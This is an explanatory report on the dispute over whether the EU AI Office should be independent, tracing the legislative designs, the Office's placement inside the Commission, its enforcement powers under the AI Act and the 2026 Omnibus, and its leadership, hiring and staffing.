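# The dispute over an independent EU AI Office

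## Two first designs: the Commission's AI Board and Parliament's AI Office, 2021 to 2023

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems in areas like hiring, credit and policing. It also covers general-purpose AI models, including those behind chatbots. While working on the law between 2021 and 2023, the EU institutions disagreed about who should apply it at European level. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed little more than a committee of national regulators, which it would chair. The European Parliament wanted a separate European body with its own staff, budget and director. The AI Office that was eventually created is part of the Commission, as the European Parliamentary Research Service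 (2026) notes.

The dispute was about both capacity and trust. The Commission enforces some EU laws, but it also conducts trade and industrial policy, so it may investigate an AI company while trying to attract that company's investment. A body outside the Commission would not have that conflict of interest, but it might have others, depending on who sat on its board and who funded it.

The Commission proposes EU laws, which Parliament and the Council then amend and adopt. Parliament's members (MEPs) are directly elected, and the Council represents the governments of the member states. The two chambers legislated on the AI Act as equals, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Artificial intelligence act*. Each chamber first settles its own position, and negotiators from both then meet the Commission in closed talks, known as trilogues, to agree on a final text. The designs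 of 2021, 2022 and 2023 were therefore bargaining positions, and none became law unchanged.

### What kind of body?

All the drafts left most daily enforcement to national authorities, which check AI systems on the market and can order a company to fix or withdraw them. The open question was what to put above those authorities.

A board is the lightest option. It is a standing meeting of national representatives, led by whoever chairs it, that gives advice and has almost no budget. It usually has no legal personality, so it cannot hire anyone, sign a contract or go to court in its own name. Some boards are stronger. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, has legal personality and can settle certain disputes between them with binding decisions.

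A Commission department has far more staff and money, but both belong to the Commission, which also appoints the department's head. Officials prepare the decisions, and the Commission takes them in its own name. Such a department can have strong powers, including the power to fine, without any independence from the Commission.

An EU agency sits outside the Commission's departments and has legal personality, its own budget (often funded largely from the general EU budget) and a management board, which typically appoints the executive director. Its power to make decisions depends on the law that creates it and on the Meroni doctrine, the EU court's rule that agencies may receive only clearly bounded powers. Many agencies mainly advise, so a body's independence is a separate matter from its power to make decisions.

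### The Commission's Board

The Commission's proposal, published on 21 April 2021, would have created a European Artificial Intelligence Board under Articles 56 to 58. Its members would be the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees how the EU institutions handle personal data, and the national supervisory authorities, each represented by its head or an equivalent senior official. The Commission would chair the Board, convene its meetings and prepare its agenda. It would also provide administrative and analytical support, as the Board would have no secretariat of its own. Members could adopt rules of procedure by simple majority, but only with the Commission's consent.

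Under Article 56, the Board would give "advice and assistance to the Commission" for three purposes: to help the national authorities and the Commission cooperate, to contribute to guidance on emerging issues, and to assist in applying the law consistently. The Council of the EU (2022) kept these purposes in a working draft. Under Article 58, the Board would collect and share expertise, encourage uniform administrative practice and issue opinions or recommendations on matters such as technical standards. None of the three articles allowed it to open an investigation, demand documents, order a product off the market or impose a fine. National authorities would do those things, and the Commission would decide where they clashed.

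The Commission had modelled much of the AI Act on EU product-safety law, under which national authorities already police goods such as toys and machinery. That model does not require a European regulator, only a forum for exchanging information and a way to settle disputes between authorities. But unlike a batch of faulty toys, an AI system can reach users in every member state at once, and twenty-seven authorities with very unequal resources may then face the same technically difficult question.

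Two existing regulators, the EDPB and the EDPS, objected within weeks. Their *Joint Opinion 5/2021*, issued in June 2021, criticised the "predominant role" the proposal gave the Commission, which would sit on the Board, chair it and hold what they called a right of veto over its rules of procedure. The regulators said a European AI body needed to be "independent from any political influence". They argued that the Board should be able to act on its own initiative instead of only assisting the Commission, and noted that it had no enforcement power.

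The EDPB and EDPS proposed fairly modest remedies and did not ask for an agency. They wanted the Board to have a clear legal status and the right to propose changes to the annexes that defined AI techniques and listed high-risk systems. They also suggested a single contact point for each AI system. Where an organisation operated in more than half of the member states, the Board could name the national authority responsible for enforcing the law on that system. This would have given the Board a real decision to make, but only about which authority would act, not about whether the organisation had broken the law.

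The EDPB and EDPS also wanted the national supervisors to be completely independent. The proposal required national authorities to be organised so as to safeguard objectivity and impartiality, but it did not require them to be independent, and it obliged them to report to the Commission. The two regulators wanted data protection authorities to take on the supervisory role, which gave them an obvious stake in the outcome, because a more autonomous Board would then have been made up of their own members. Their reading of Articles 56 to 58 is nonetheless correct.

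### What the Council changed

The member states also disliked the Commission's control over the Board. In May 2022 France, which then chaired the Council's meetings, circulated a draft to strengthen the Board's role and give it more autonomy. According to Agence Europe's *French Presidency details structure and powers of future European Artificial Intelligence Committee*, the draft provided for eight independent experts, selected by the national representatives. Ministers agreed on the Council's negotiating position, or "general approach", on 6 December (Council of the EU, *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 6 December 2022*, 2022), and it no longer included the experts.

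Under the Council of the EU's position, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), a member-state representative would chair the Board. The Commission would attend without a vote and would still convene meetings and draft agendas, but at the chair's request. The national representatives would adopt the rules of procedure by a two-thirds majority and would no longer need the Commission's consent. They could issue opinions on their own initiative and support cross-border investigations if the national authorities concerned agreed.

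The Council of the EU's changes to the Board met several of the data protection regulators' complaints but did not make it independent in the sense they had meant. The Commission had proposed a Board made up of the heads of the national supervisory authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). The Council replaced the heads with one representative per member state, designated by that state for a three-year term, renewable once, and reduced the EDPS from member to observer. These changes would have given national governments more influence over the Board and the Commission less. The Board would have remained advisory, and the Commission would still have had the last word when national authorities disagreed.

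### Parliament's Office

Parliament had shown interest in a European AI agency well before the AI Act. In a February 2017 resolution on robotics, it asked the Commission to consider an agency for robotics and artificial intelligence. In October 2020 it adopted a less definite resolution, asking for EU-level coordination by the Commission or another EU body.

The idea returned in a proposal that DIGITAL SME's *The case for an EU AI Agency* dates to November 2022. Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, were the rapporteurs, the two MEPs who steered the law through Parliament. They circulated compromise amendments that replaced the Board with an AI Office. Competition Policy International's *MEPs Push For New Office To Enforce The EU's AI Rulebook*, which summarises a report by the news site Euractiv, describes the Office as "a little short of a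 new EU agency". It would be independent but accountable to Parliament and the Council.

Under the draft, if national authorities seriously disagreed, the Office would have to issue a binding decision within three months on which of them was competent to enforce. Its other work consisted of support, training, opinions and recommendations.

The rapporteurs reportedly stopped short of proposing an agency because of money, though the evidence is thin. Competition Policy International mentions earlier resistance from conservative MEPs "for budgetary reasons". Its second summary, *EU Looks To Create AI Definition & Data Act Amendments*, adds member states to the past opponents without giving their reasons. Both summaries draw on Euractiv's reporting, and neither names an MEP or government. It is plausible that the rapporteurs trimmed their plan to keep a majority together, since a new agency needs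 staff and funding for years, but neither summary gives their own explanation.

Some supporters wanted an agency for reasons other than independence. DIGITAL SME, an association of small digital companies, acknowledged the budgetary concerns but thought a central body would be worth the cost because it would pool scarce technical expertise, train national authorities, and help small firms follow the rules and find funding. The association said little about independence from the Commission. Its agency would have been partly a regulator and partly a support service for the European AI industry, a mix of roles similar to the one that makes critics uneasy about the Commission.

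Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The vote covered hundreds of amendments to the whole law, so the margin does not measure support for the Office itself.

#### Legal form and control

Article 56 of the adopted text defined the Office as "an independent body of the Union" with legal personality and a seat in Brussels. The European Parliament required that it be adequately funded and staffed, but did not specify a budget, a staff number or a source of revenue. A management board would adopt the budget, decide on strategy and internal structure, and appoint the executive director.

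Each member state's supervisory authority would have one seat and one vote on that board. The Commission, the EDPS, the EU's cybersecurity agency and its Fundamental Rights Agency would each have a seat but no vote. The voting members would elect a chair from among themselves for a four-year term, renewable once. An advisory forum of companies, civil society, trade unions and academics would give its views but have no part in running the Office.

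The executive director answered to the management board and could neither seek nor take instructions from any government or other body. Parliament and the Council could summon the director to report, and the EU's rules on public access to documents applied to the Office's files. The director personally had weaker protection, because the management board could shorten the director's term or remove the director. The articles on the Office set out no grounds for doing so and left the procedure to the board's own rules.

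Mondaq's *European Parliament adopts negotiating mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) describes this as member-state control through the management board. That is accurate but incomplete, because the European Parliament had also changed who would represent the member states. Each country was to designate a single supervisory authority, whose members could not take instructions from anyone. On paper, this put regulators rather than governments in control of the Office, but in practice much would have depended on how independent each national regulator was and whether its government funded it properly.

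#### Tasks without sanctions

The Office had a long list of tasks, lettered (a) to (s). It would advise the Commission and the national authorities, monitor how they applied the law, mediate in serious disagreements and publish an annual report. It could examine questions on its own initiative, which the Commission's Board could not. It would also recommend changes to the lists of banned practices and high-risk systems. Several tasks concerned "foundation models", the term Parliament then used for models trained on broad data and adaptable to many uses. The Office would monitor these models, hold a regular dialogue with their developers, issue guidelines on what counts as a large training run and keep a record of known large runs.

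Parliament's AI Office could not impose fines. Parliament left these to the member states, including fines for foundation models, which could reach €10 million or 2% of a company's worldwide turnover. National authorities would only report their fines to the Office once a year. Parliament did create joint investigations for large cross-border cases, such as an infringement likely to affect at least 45 million people in more than one member state. The Office would coordinate these, but national authorities kept the investigative powers. The Commission kept the power to amend the list of high-risk systems and to issue guidelines, after consulting the Office. Parliament also dropped the binding decision on competence from the November draft and had the Office "serve as a mediator" instead.

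Parliament's Office had most of the features that usually define an EU agency: legal personality, its own management and its own budget. Yet Parliament still treated an agency as a later possibility. Two years after the law began to apply, the Commission was to assess whether the Office needed more resources and stronger enforcement powers. Five years after, it was to report on enforcement as a whole and, where appropriate, propose changes that took account of "the need for an Union agency". Parliament had in effect postponed the argument about a real enforcer and left the Commission, which had the most to lose, to reopen it.

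### One disagreement, two procedures

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and employers in Spain and Germany use it. The Spanish authority finds that the software treats older applicants unfairly because of defects in its training data, and orders the company to fix it. The company refuses. Spain bars the software from its own market and notifies the Commission and the other countries. The German authority, which has also examined the software and considers it lawful, objects within the three months allowed.

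Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, the objection sends the case to the Commission. It consults Spain and the company, evaluates the ban, and decides within nine months of the original notification whether it is justified. If it is, every member state must make sure the software is withdrawn from its market. If not, Spain must lift the ban. The Board has no part in this procedure. The Commission, as chair, could put the matter on the Board's agenda, and the members could offer an opinion, which the Commission would be free to ignore. The Council's version of December 2022 differs little for this case. The Board could give its opinion unasked, but the Commission would still decide within the same nine months.

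In Parliament's version, more happens before the case reaches the Commission. The two authorities must share information and try to reach a consensus. The authority of the country where the infringement took place leads, but this rule is awkward here because, in the Spanish view, the infringement took place in both countries. The binding decision in the rapporteurs' earlier draft would have settled that point. Under the adopted text, the Office cannot impose a decision, but it can mediate and issue its own opinion. If the software affects enough people, the Office can also coordinate a joint investigation, so that both authorities at least work from the same evidence.

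If Spain and Germany still disagree, the European Parliament's version, like the earlier one, has the Commission decide whether the Spanish ban stands. Parliament shortened the deadline for that decision from nine months to three, or to 60 days for banned practices, but drafted the change carelessly. The three months for deciding run from the same notification as the three months for objecting, so a German objection on the last day would leave the Commission no time to decide.

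One provision, Article 67(4) of Parliament's text, does appear to give the AI Office a binding power. It applies when software complies with the AI Act but a member state, such as Spain, still considers it a serious risk to fundamental rights. The Commission evaluates the Spanish measure, and then "the AI Office shall decide" whether it is justified. In the next paragraph, however, the Commission communicates "its decision". Parliament may have meant to give the Office a binding power in these narrow cases, but a drafting error seems more likely, because the Office's task list includes no such power and the Commission makes the decision under the ordinary procedure.

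In the hiring software case, the Commission would still have made the decision, but the Office would have changed how the case was prepared, and perhaps its tone, because the Commission would have had to consider an outside body's opinion. If Spain had never acted, because its authority was short of staff or reluctant to take on a large employer, neither the Board nor the Office could have ordered it to start.

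## The December 2023 compromise: an AI Office inside the Commission

Negotiators from Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on the AI Act on the night of 8 to 9 December 2023. The deal kept Parliament's name, "AI Office", but not the body Parliament had designed. The Office would be part of the Commission, with no legal personality, management board or budget of its own. There would also be a Board of member-state representatives, much as the Council had wanted.

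Rules for general-purpose models help explain why the deal included a central office. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no such rules. It regulated AI systems according to their use, such as ranking job applicants, and national authorities could plausibly check those systems. A general-purpose model has no single use. One company trains it, often outside the EU, and thousands of others may build products on it, so it makes little sense to divide its supervision by country. Parliament added duties for these models in June 2023 but left the fines to the member states. The negotiators gave both supervision and fines to the Commission. The official reason, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of *Recital 162*, is to make the best use of "centralised Union expertise and synergies". That is a good argument for a single European enforcer, but an agency could also have centralised the expertise.

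It is unclear why Parliament gave up a separate body, because the talks were closed and neither the recital nor Agence Europe's *AI Act*, a news report from January 2024, explains it. The budget worries of 2022 and the time needed to build an agency may have contributed, but this is conjecture. The final text gives a clearer indication of what each side gained. Parliament obtained a European enforcer that could fine model developers, and a commitment to reconsider an agency later. National governments kept their Board and left most AI systems to their own authorities. The Commission probably gained most, because it acquired an exclusive power that was not in its 2021 proposal.

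### A decision the Commission took alone

The Commission created the AI Office by its own decision on 24 January 2024, while Parliament and the Council were still examining the December deal. The decision took effect on 21 February, before the AI Act entered into force on 1 August.

The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) makes the Office part of the administrative structure of DG CONNECT, the Commission department for digital policy. The Office is subject to that department's annual management plan and follows the Commission's internal processes. The Decision has no rules on who heads the Office, how long the head serves or whose instructions the head may take, all of which Parliament's 2023 text had covered.

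The Office also began without money of its own. Its officials were to come from DG CONNECT's existing staff. The Commission would pay for other staff by redeploying administrative funds from the Digital Europe Programme, which funds digital projects across the EU, and would cover operating costs from the programme's budget for artificial intelligence.

The Office's tasks include evaluating models, investigating possible infringements and "assisting in the preparation of decisions of the Commission". Article 2 of the Decision also tasks it with supporting the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI and contributing to the EU's competitiveness. The conflict between enforcement and industrial policy therefore exists within the Office as well as in the wider Commission. One argument for combining these roles is that officials who work with developers every day learn how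 the technology is changing, and DIGITAL SME had wanted an agency with both. But when the roles clash, the Office's head has no outside management board to turn to.

Because the Commission created the AI Office by its own decision, it can reorganise the Office by another decision. The AI Act limits this freedom only a little. *Article 88*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires the Commission to entrust supervision of general-purpose models to the AI Office, but "without prejudice to the powers of organisation of the Commission".

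### Who acts in law

The AI Office is legally part of the Commission, although many articles of the AI Act give it tasks as if it were a separate authority. In AGORA's *EU AI Act*, an unofficial full-text copy, Article 3(47) defines the Office as "the Commission's function" of contributing to the implementation and supervision of the rules. References to the Office "shall be construed as references to the Commission". Article 64, which covers the Office itself, originally had two short paragraphs. As reproduced in Springlex's *Article 64 AI Office*, they require the Commission to develop the EU's AI expertise through the Office and the member states to facilitate the Office's tasks.

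If officials at the Office suspect that the developer of an advanced model has not assessed the risk of its use in cyberattacks, they may do all the work on the case, from the first letter to the draft decision. In law, however, the Commission opens and decides the case, and a developer that wants to challenge the decision must sue the Commission. The EU's Court of Justice can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Recital 169*. National authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers over model developers but cannot use those powers themselves.

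### Powers over model developers

The developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Until then the Office could only engage with developers informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The Commission now has three powers of increasing severity. It can demand documents and information under Article 91, evaluate a model and require access to it under Article 92, and require changes under Article 93. It can request that a developer take measures to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

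The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves these formal powers for cases where talks are not enough, according to its public question-and-answer page *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Companies that build AI systems on someone else's model can also complain about that model's developer through a channel the Commission described in *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

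Under the European Commission's online text of *Article 101*, fines for model developers can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The ceiling is therefore €3 billion for a company with a turnover of €100 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €200 million. The Commission can fine a developer only if it finds that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and it must first send the developer its preliminary findings and give it an opportunity to respond. Besides breaking the main rules, a developer can also be fined for withholding information or refusing access to a model.

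The higher figure of 7% concerns a different part of the law, the rules on prohibited practices. *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, lists the ceiling for those fines as 7% of turnover or €35 million. Under the original Act, member states set and imposed these fines. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to impose them in the cases that new amendments assigned to it.

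### Powers over AI systems: the Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed these amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council approved it on 29 June, and the Office's new powers applied from 2 August, according to the monitoring service Digital Policy Alert.

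The original Act already gave the Office a role in supervising AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus as adopted, makes this competence exclusive and extends it to cases where the system and the model come from different companies in the same corporate group. It also adds AI systems that are part of the very large online platforms and search engines that the Commission supervises under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content. Several exceptions apply to systems built on a group's own model, including those used in critical infrastructure, the administration of justice and products covered by other EU safety laws.

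If the maker of the software that ranks job applicants in Spain and Germany built it on another company's model, the two national authorities keep the case. If the maker used its own general-purpose model, only the Commission may now act against the maker, though national authorities generally still supervise the employers who use the software. The Spanish authority can send the Office a reasoned request to assess the matter. The Office must reply within four months, either saying that it intends to act or giving its reasons for not acting. Such a case is still some way off, because the same amendments postponed the requirements for high-risk hiring software to 2 December 2027. For now, the Office's work on AI systems mainly concerns prohibited practices and transparency rules.

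Its powers over these systems are in some ways stronger than its powers over models. Officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Articles 88 to 94, on models, contain no comparable power of inspection. Where national law requires a judge to authorise an inspection, the judge may check that it is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not review whether it is necessary. The Office can also make a company's promises legally binding, or impose daily penalties on a company that refuses to cooperate. The amendments describe all these powers, including those to adopt decisions and impose fines, as the Office's, but they leave Article 3(47) unchanged, so each decision is still legally the Commission's.

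#### From a duty to a choice

The member states weakened one part of the new procedure. The first compromise text from Cyprus, which chaired the Council of the EU in early 2026, required the Office to open proceedings when it reasonably suspected an infringement. The second text, which the Council prepared for a meeting on 18 February 2026, only allowed it to do so, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*. The final law kept this discretion. Under Article 75a(2), an Office with reasonable grounds for suspicion "may adopt a decision to start an investigation".

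There are practical reasons to let the Office choose which suspicions to investigate, since a duty to investigate every reasonable one could tie up a small staff in minor cases. But political pressure is also easiest to apply before a case exists. The Office must adopt and publish a decision when it finds an infringement, and it must also publish any decision to close an investigation without finding one. If it never opens an investigation, it owes reasons only to a national authority that has made a formal request. An independent agency might well have had the same discretion, but its officials would not have answered to the Commission.

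The Commission's draft procedural rules do not restore the duty. The amendments would not allow them to, because the amendments authorise such rules only on limitation periods, access to the case file and the disclosure of information. In November, the campaign group Future of Life Institute broadly supported the draft in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) and asked for better protection of third parties who give the Commission information and for equal treatment on time limits.

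### Advisers and committees

Three bodies advise the Office: the AI Board, a scientific panel of independent experts, and an advisory forum of companies, civil society and academics. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, all three support those who apply the law. They also depend on the Office, which under the 2024 Decision provides the Board's secretariat and gives the forum and the panel administrative support, including organising meetings and preparing documents. The data protection regulators had raised a similar concern in 2021 about a Board that the Commission would run.

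The panel has the most specific power, which is to send the Office a "qualified alert", with reasons, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the criteria for a model with systemic risk. The European Commission says the panel has 60 members. The Commission appointed them on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Members must be independent of any AI provider.

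Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Recital 163* says the panel's alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". The binding text is weaker. Under *Article 90*, as published online by the European Commission, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, once it has informed the Board. The panel therefore cannot force the Commission to act, though its alerts can make a danger awkward to ignore, especially if they become public.

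The Board cannot overrule the Commission either. The Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion when assessing whether a code of practice for model developers covers their legal duties, but it need not follow that opinion. Governments have more control when the Commission makes general rules. For some of these, including the detailed procedure for fining model developers, the Commission must submit its draft to a committee of member-state representatives, which can block it. Parliament or the Council can also veto certain amendments the Commission makes to the Act's technical provisions. Neither the committee nor the veto applies to decisions in individual cases, which only the Court of Justice can overrule. The Court can also cancel, reduce or increase fines.

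The main academic assessment of the structure dates from before most of these powers applied. In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) compared three possible designs: a department within the Commission, an EU agency at arm's length from it, and a hybrid in which a Commission department works with one or more agencies. The Office as created fits the first design, which in their view gives the Commission the most control. They preferred the hybrid because they thought it was the most likely to adapt to disruption and keep working. They also proposed removing redundancies in the Office and the bodies around it.

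They argue briefly that the hybrid balances the strengths and weaknesses of the other designs, but they do not show how similar bodies have performed. They also cite a finding that most EU agencies keep strong ties to the Commission department they regard as their "parent". This complicates the argument for independence, because an AI agency might be less distant from DG CONNECT than its statute would suggest.

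Novelli and colleagues also point to a problem that turning the Office into an agency would not solve. Developers can contest the Commission's decision to classify a model as posing systemic risk, and may take the dispute to court. That protects them from errors, but it also gives rich companies a way to delay the stricter rules.

### The review clause

The negotiators left the Office's future open. Under the European Commission's online text of *Article 112*, the Commission must evaluate the Office by 2 August 2028. It must examine whether the Office has enough powers, and whether it is necessary "to upgrade the AI Office and its enforcement competences" and increase its resources. It then reports to Parliament and the Council. The Act does not define "upgrade", and the paragraph of Article 112 on this evaluation does not mention an agency or require a legislative proposal.

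By 2 August 2029, and every four years after that, the Commission must report on the Act and assess "the possible need for a Union agency" to remedy any shortcomings in enforcement. A separate assessment of enforcement is due by 2 August 2031. Both reports must include a proposal to amend the law "where appropriate", so the Commission decides whether to propose changes.

The reviews due in 2028 and 2031 follow the timetable in Parliament's 2023 text. Under that text, the Commission would have assessed a separate body, but now it will assess part of itself. It must take into account the findings of Parliament, the Council and the Board, but it writes the report. The first evaluation may come too early to reveal much about AI systems. The Omnibus kept the deadline of 2 August 2028 but delayed the rules for high-risk systems. By that date, the rules for uses such as hiring will have applied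 for only eight months, and the rules for AI in regulated products will start to apply that same day.

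## How the Office has been led, staffed and used

### The choice of director

The Commission's January 2024 Decision set no rules for choosing the AI Office's head. In March, the Commission said that it would start looking once the AI Act had received final approval, and that "commission procedures will apply" to management posts, according to Kroet (2024), in *Commission to look for head of AI Office*. Two names were already circulating: Dragoș Tudorache, who had helped steer the Act through Parliament, and Lucilla Sioli, the Commission's director for AI and digital industry.

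Three MEPs from different political groups wanted a more open search. On 11 April, Van Sparrentak, Hahn and Voss (2024) submitted a written question to the Commission, *Selection procedure for and profile of the director*. They asked how the selection would work, how the Commission would attract candidates with international expertise, and whether those candidates would attend public hearings in Parliament. They described a suitable director as "an international expert in the field with a proven track record" who could also withstand heavy lobbying.

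The Commission said little in public about who would lead the Office. In mid-May Roberto Viola, the head of DG CONNECT, would not discuss the selection (Table.Media, *AI Office*, 2024). A week later EU officials suggested that a decision might come only after the summer (Kroet, *Clarity on head of AI Office likely after summer*, 2024). But the Commission named Sioli on 29 May, less than seven weeks after the MEPs' question. Sioli had been an EU official since 1997, and the new Office was a restructured version of an existing Commission unit (Kroet, *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge*, 2024).

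Sioli knew the law and the institution well, but was appointed without the international search the MEPs had asked for. A separate agency would have had no sitting director to promote, and under Parliament's 2023 text a management board of national regulators would have chosen its head. That board might still have preferred an experienced Brussels official to a scientist.

Sioli was still director in April 2026, according to a conference speaker page, AI Week's *Lucilla Sioli*.

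### Promotion and enforcement under one roof

The Office began with five units. Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024) named the heads of four: Kilian Gross for regulation, Cécile Huet for AI and robotics, Martin Bailey for the "societal benefits" of AI, and Małgorzata Nikowska for innovation and policy coordination. The fifth unit, AI safety, had no head, and the Commission had not found a lead scientific adviser, one of two advisers planned alongside the units. The Commission later added a sixth unit, for health and life science, and lists it on its page about the Office.

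Enforcement is the main work of only two of the six units, regulation and safety. The director, Lucilla Sioli, also has a mix of duties. IHI JU's *Lucilla SIOLI Bio*, an official biography, lists her as responsible for implementing the AI Act, for the EU's AI strategy, for coordinating AI research funding and for promoting innovation in sectors such as healthcare and robotics.

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, criticised this mixture in the Office's first months. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, Petropoulos and Reddel questioned the sense of "bundling innovation, safety, and regulation all into one organisation", because the aims often conflict. They suggested that if the Commission could not recruit outside scientists, the Office might have to concentrate on regulation and leave the promotion of AI to a new research institution,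 a "CERN for AI" modelled on the European physics laboratory. They did not propose an independent regulator, and the Commission could separate the two roles while keeping enforcement for itself.

The Commission presented the combination as a strength. According to Eunews (2024), Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, said that the Office would provide the expertise to implement the Act and also strengthen Europe's role in setting global standards. A presentation on the Digital Omnibus in the files of the Council of the EU makes the narrower case that an Office inside the Commission can cooperate easily with the teams that already enforce the EU's laws on online content and digital markets. This is an advantage in a case involving a chatbot built into a search engine. It supports keeping different kinds of enforcement together, but it has no bearing on whether the same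 director should also promote the industry.

A separate agency would have taken the director out of DG CONNECT's chain of command, but it could still have had more than one purpose. The Office that Parliament proposed in 2023 and the agency that DIGITAL SME wanted would both have combined supervision with support.

### Two long vacancies

The safety unit had no permanent head for about eighteen months. In December 2025 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*. By then, the rules for general-purpose models had applied for more than four months. By contrast, the American AI Safety Institute hired a former OpenAI researcher, Paul Christiano, as its head of AI safety in 2024, within months of its creation.

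The search for a lead scientific adviser, who guides the testing and evaluation of general-purpose models, took longer still. MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser* reported that the Commission was looking among its own staff. Petropoulos and Reddel objected chiefly to this plan. They doubted that any EU institution already employed a scientist of the right standing, and warned that a weak appointment would put off other good candidates.

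The Commission advertised the post of lead scientific advisor at the end of 2024 and received dozens of applications, but had appointed nobody by May 2025, according to Kroet's *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*. It said it would prefer a European. It had reason to be careful, because in 2023 it had chosen an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief competition economist, and she withdrew after politicians, including French President Emmanuel Macron, objected.

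The post went to an outside academic in summer 2026, about two years after the Office opened and as enforcement began. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* describes Abate as a professor of verification and control, a field concerned with proving that automated systems behave as intended. His appointment addressed the think tank's objection to an internal candidate.

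It is unclear whether an agency would have filled either post sooner. Its director could have recruited without waiting for the Commission's internal procedures, but a new agency would first have had to appoint that director. The argument over Scott Morton's nationality could also have arisen just as easily at an agency overseen by twenty-seven national representatives.

### Why hiring has been slow

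The vacancies were part of a wider recruitment problem, which Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* described in autumn 2025. Recent advertisements offered the equivalent of $55,000 to $120,000 a year, lightly taxed. This is good pay by most European standards, but technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars. The EU's rigid pay scales left little room to improve an offer. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited.

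Recruits generally had to be EU citizens, which narrowed the field further. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, thought there was also an unwritten political wish to balance hiring across member states. In the Scott Morton case, however, the Commission said that EU institutions could employ non-EU citizens under certain conditions. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that many sought-after European specialists had moved to the United States, or preferred cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

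The Office was also short of money. The EU plans its spending in seven-year budgets and had settled the one for 2021 to 2027 long before the Office existed, so the Office began with redeployed staff and funds.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced models, is the obvious comparison. Transformer, citing the Centre for Future Generations, put the Institute's initial funding at £100 million (about $135 million) and the AI Office's at €46.5 million (about $55 million). In August 2025 the Institute had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. It could pay more than the usual civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. At least two people left the Office for the Institute that year.

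The comparison favours the UK in one respect, because the Institute has no AI law to enforce and can spend its time on research, while the Office also needs lawyers and case handlers. Yet the Institute is part of a British government department and has no more formal independence than the Office. It recruited quickly because ministers gave it money and exempted it from many of the ordinary rules.

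An EU agency would probably have met most of the same obstacles. EU agencies generally follow the same staff regulations as the Commission, including the pay grades and the citizenship requirement. One created in 2024 would have drawn on the same seven-year budget, and Parliament wanted its proposed Office to be in Brussels. A separate budget would have made any shortfall easier to see and made it harder for DG CONNECT to move money elsewhere, but it would not have guaranteed more money.

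The Office still attracted specialists. Transformer reported that two recruitment rounds in 2024 had brought in 27 technology specialists. The safety unit's first member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the research institute RAND. Simon Möller came from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's Institute. The Office can also draw on its scientific panel for expertise it could not easily afford to employ, though the members serve only two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

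### How many people work there?

Published staff figures vary widely, mainly because some count the whole Office and others only one unit. In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told an MEP that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). A month later, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a figure of 36, which covered only the unit that evaluates models. On 31 July an Associated Press story, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (ABC News, 2026), reported that the Office was adding 38 more people.

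| Date | Whole Office | Safety unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | about 60, with 140 planned | not given | Kroet |
| May 2025 | 100, with 140 planned by the end of the year | not given | Kroet |
| Autumn 2025 | more than 125, with 35 more planned by the end of the year | not given | Transformer |
| June 2026 | more than 140 | more than 40 | Pisonero Hernández |
| July 2026 | 38 more announced | 36 in the "evaluation unit" | ABC News; Stan |

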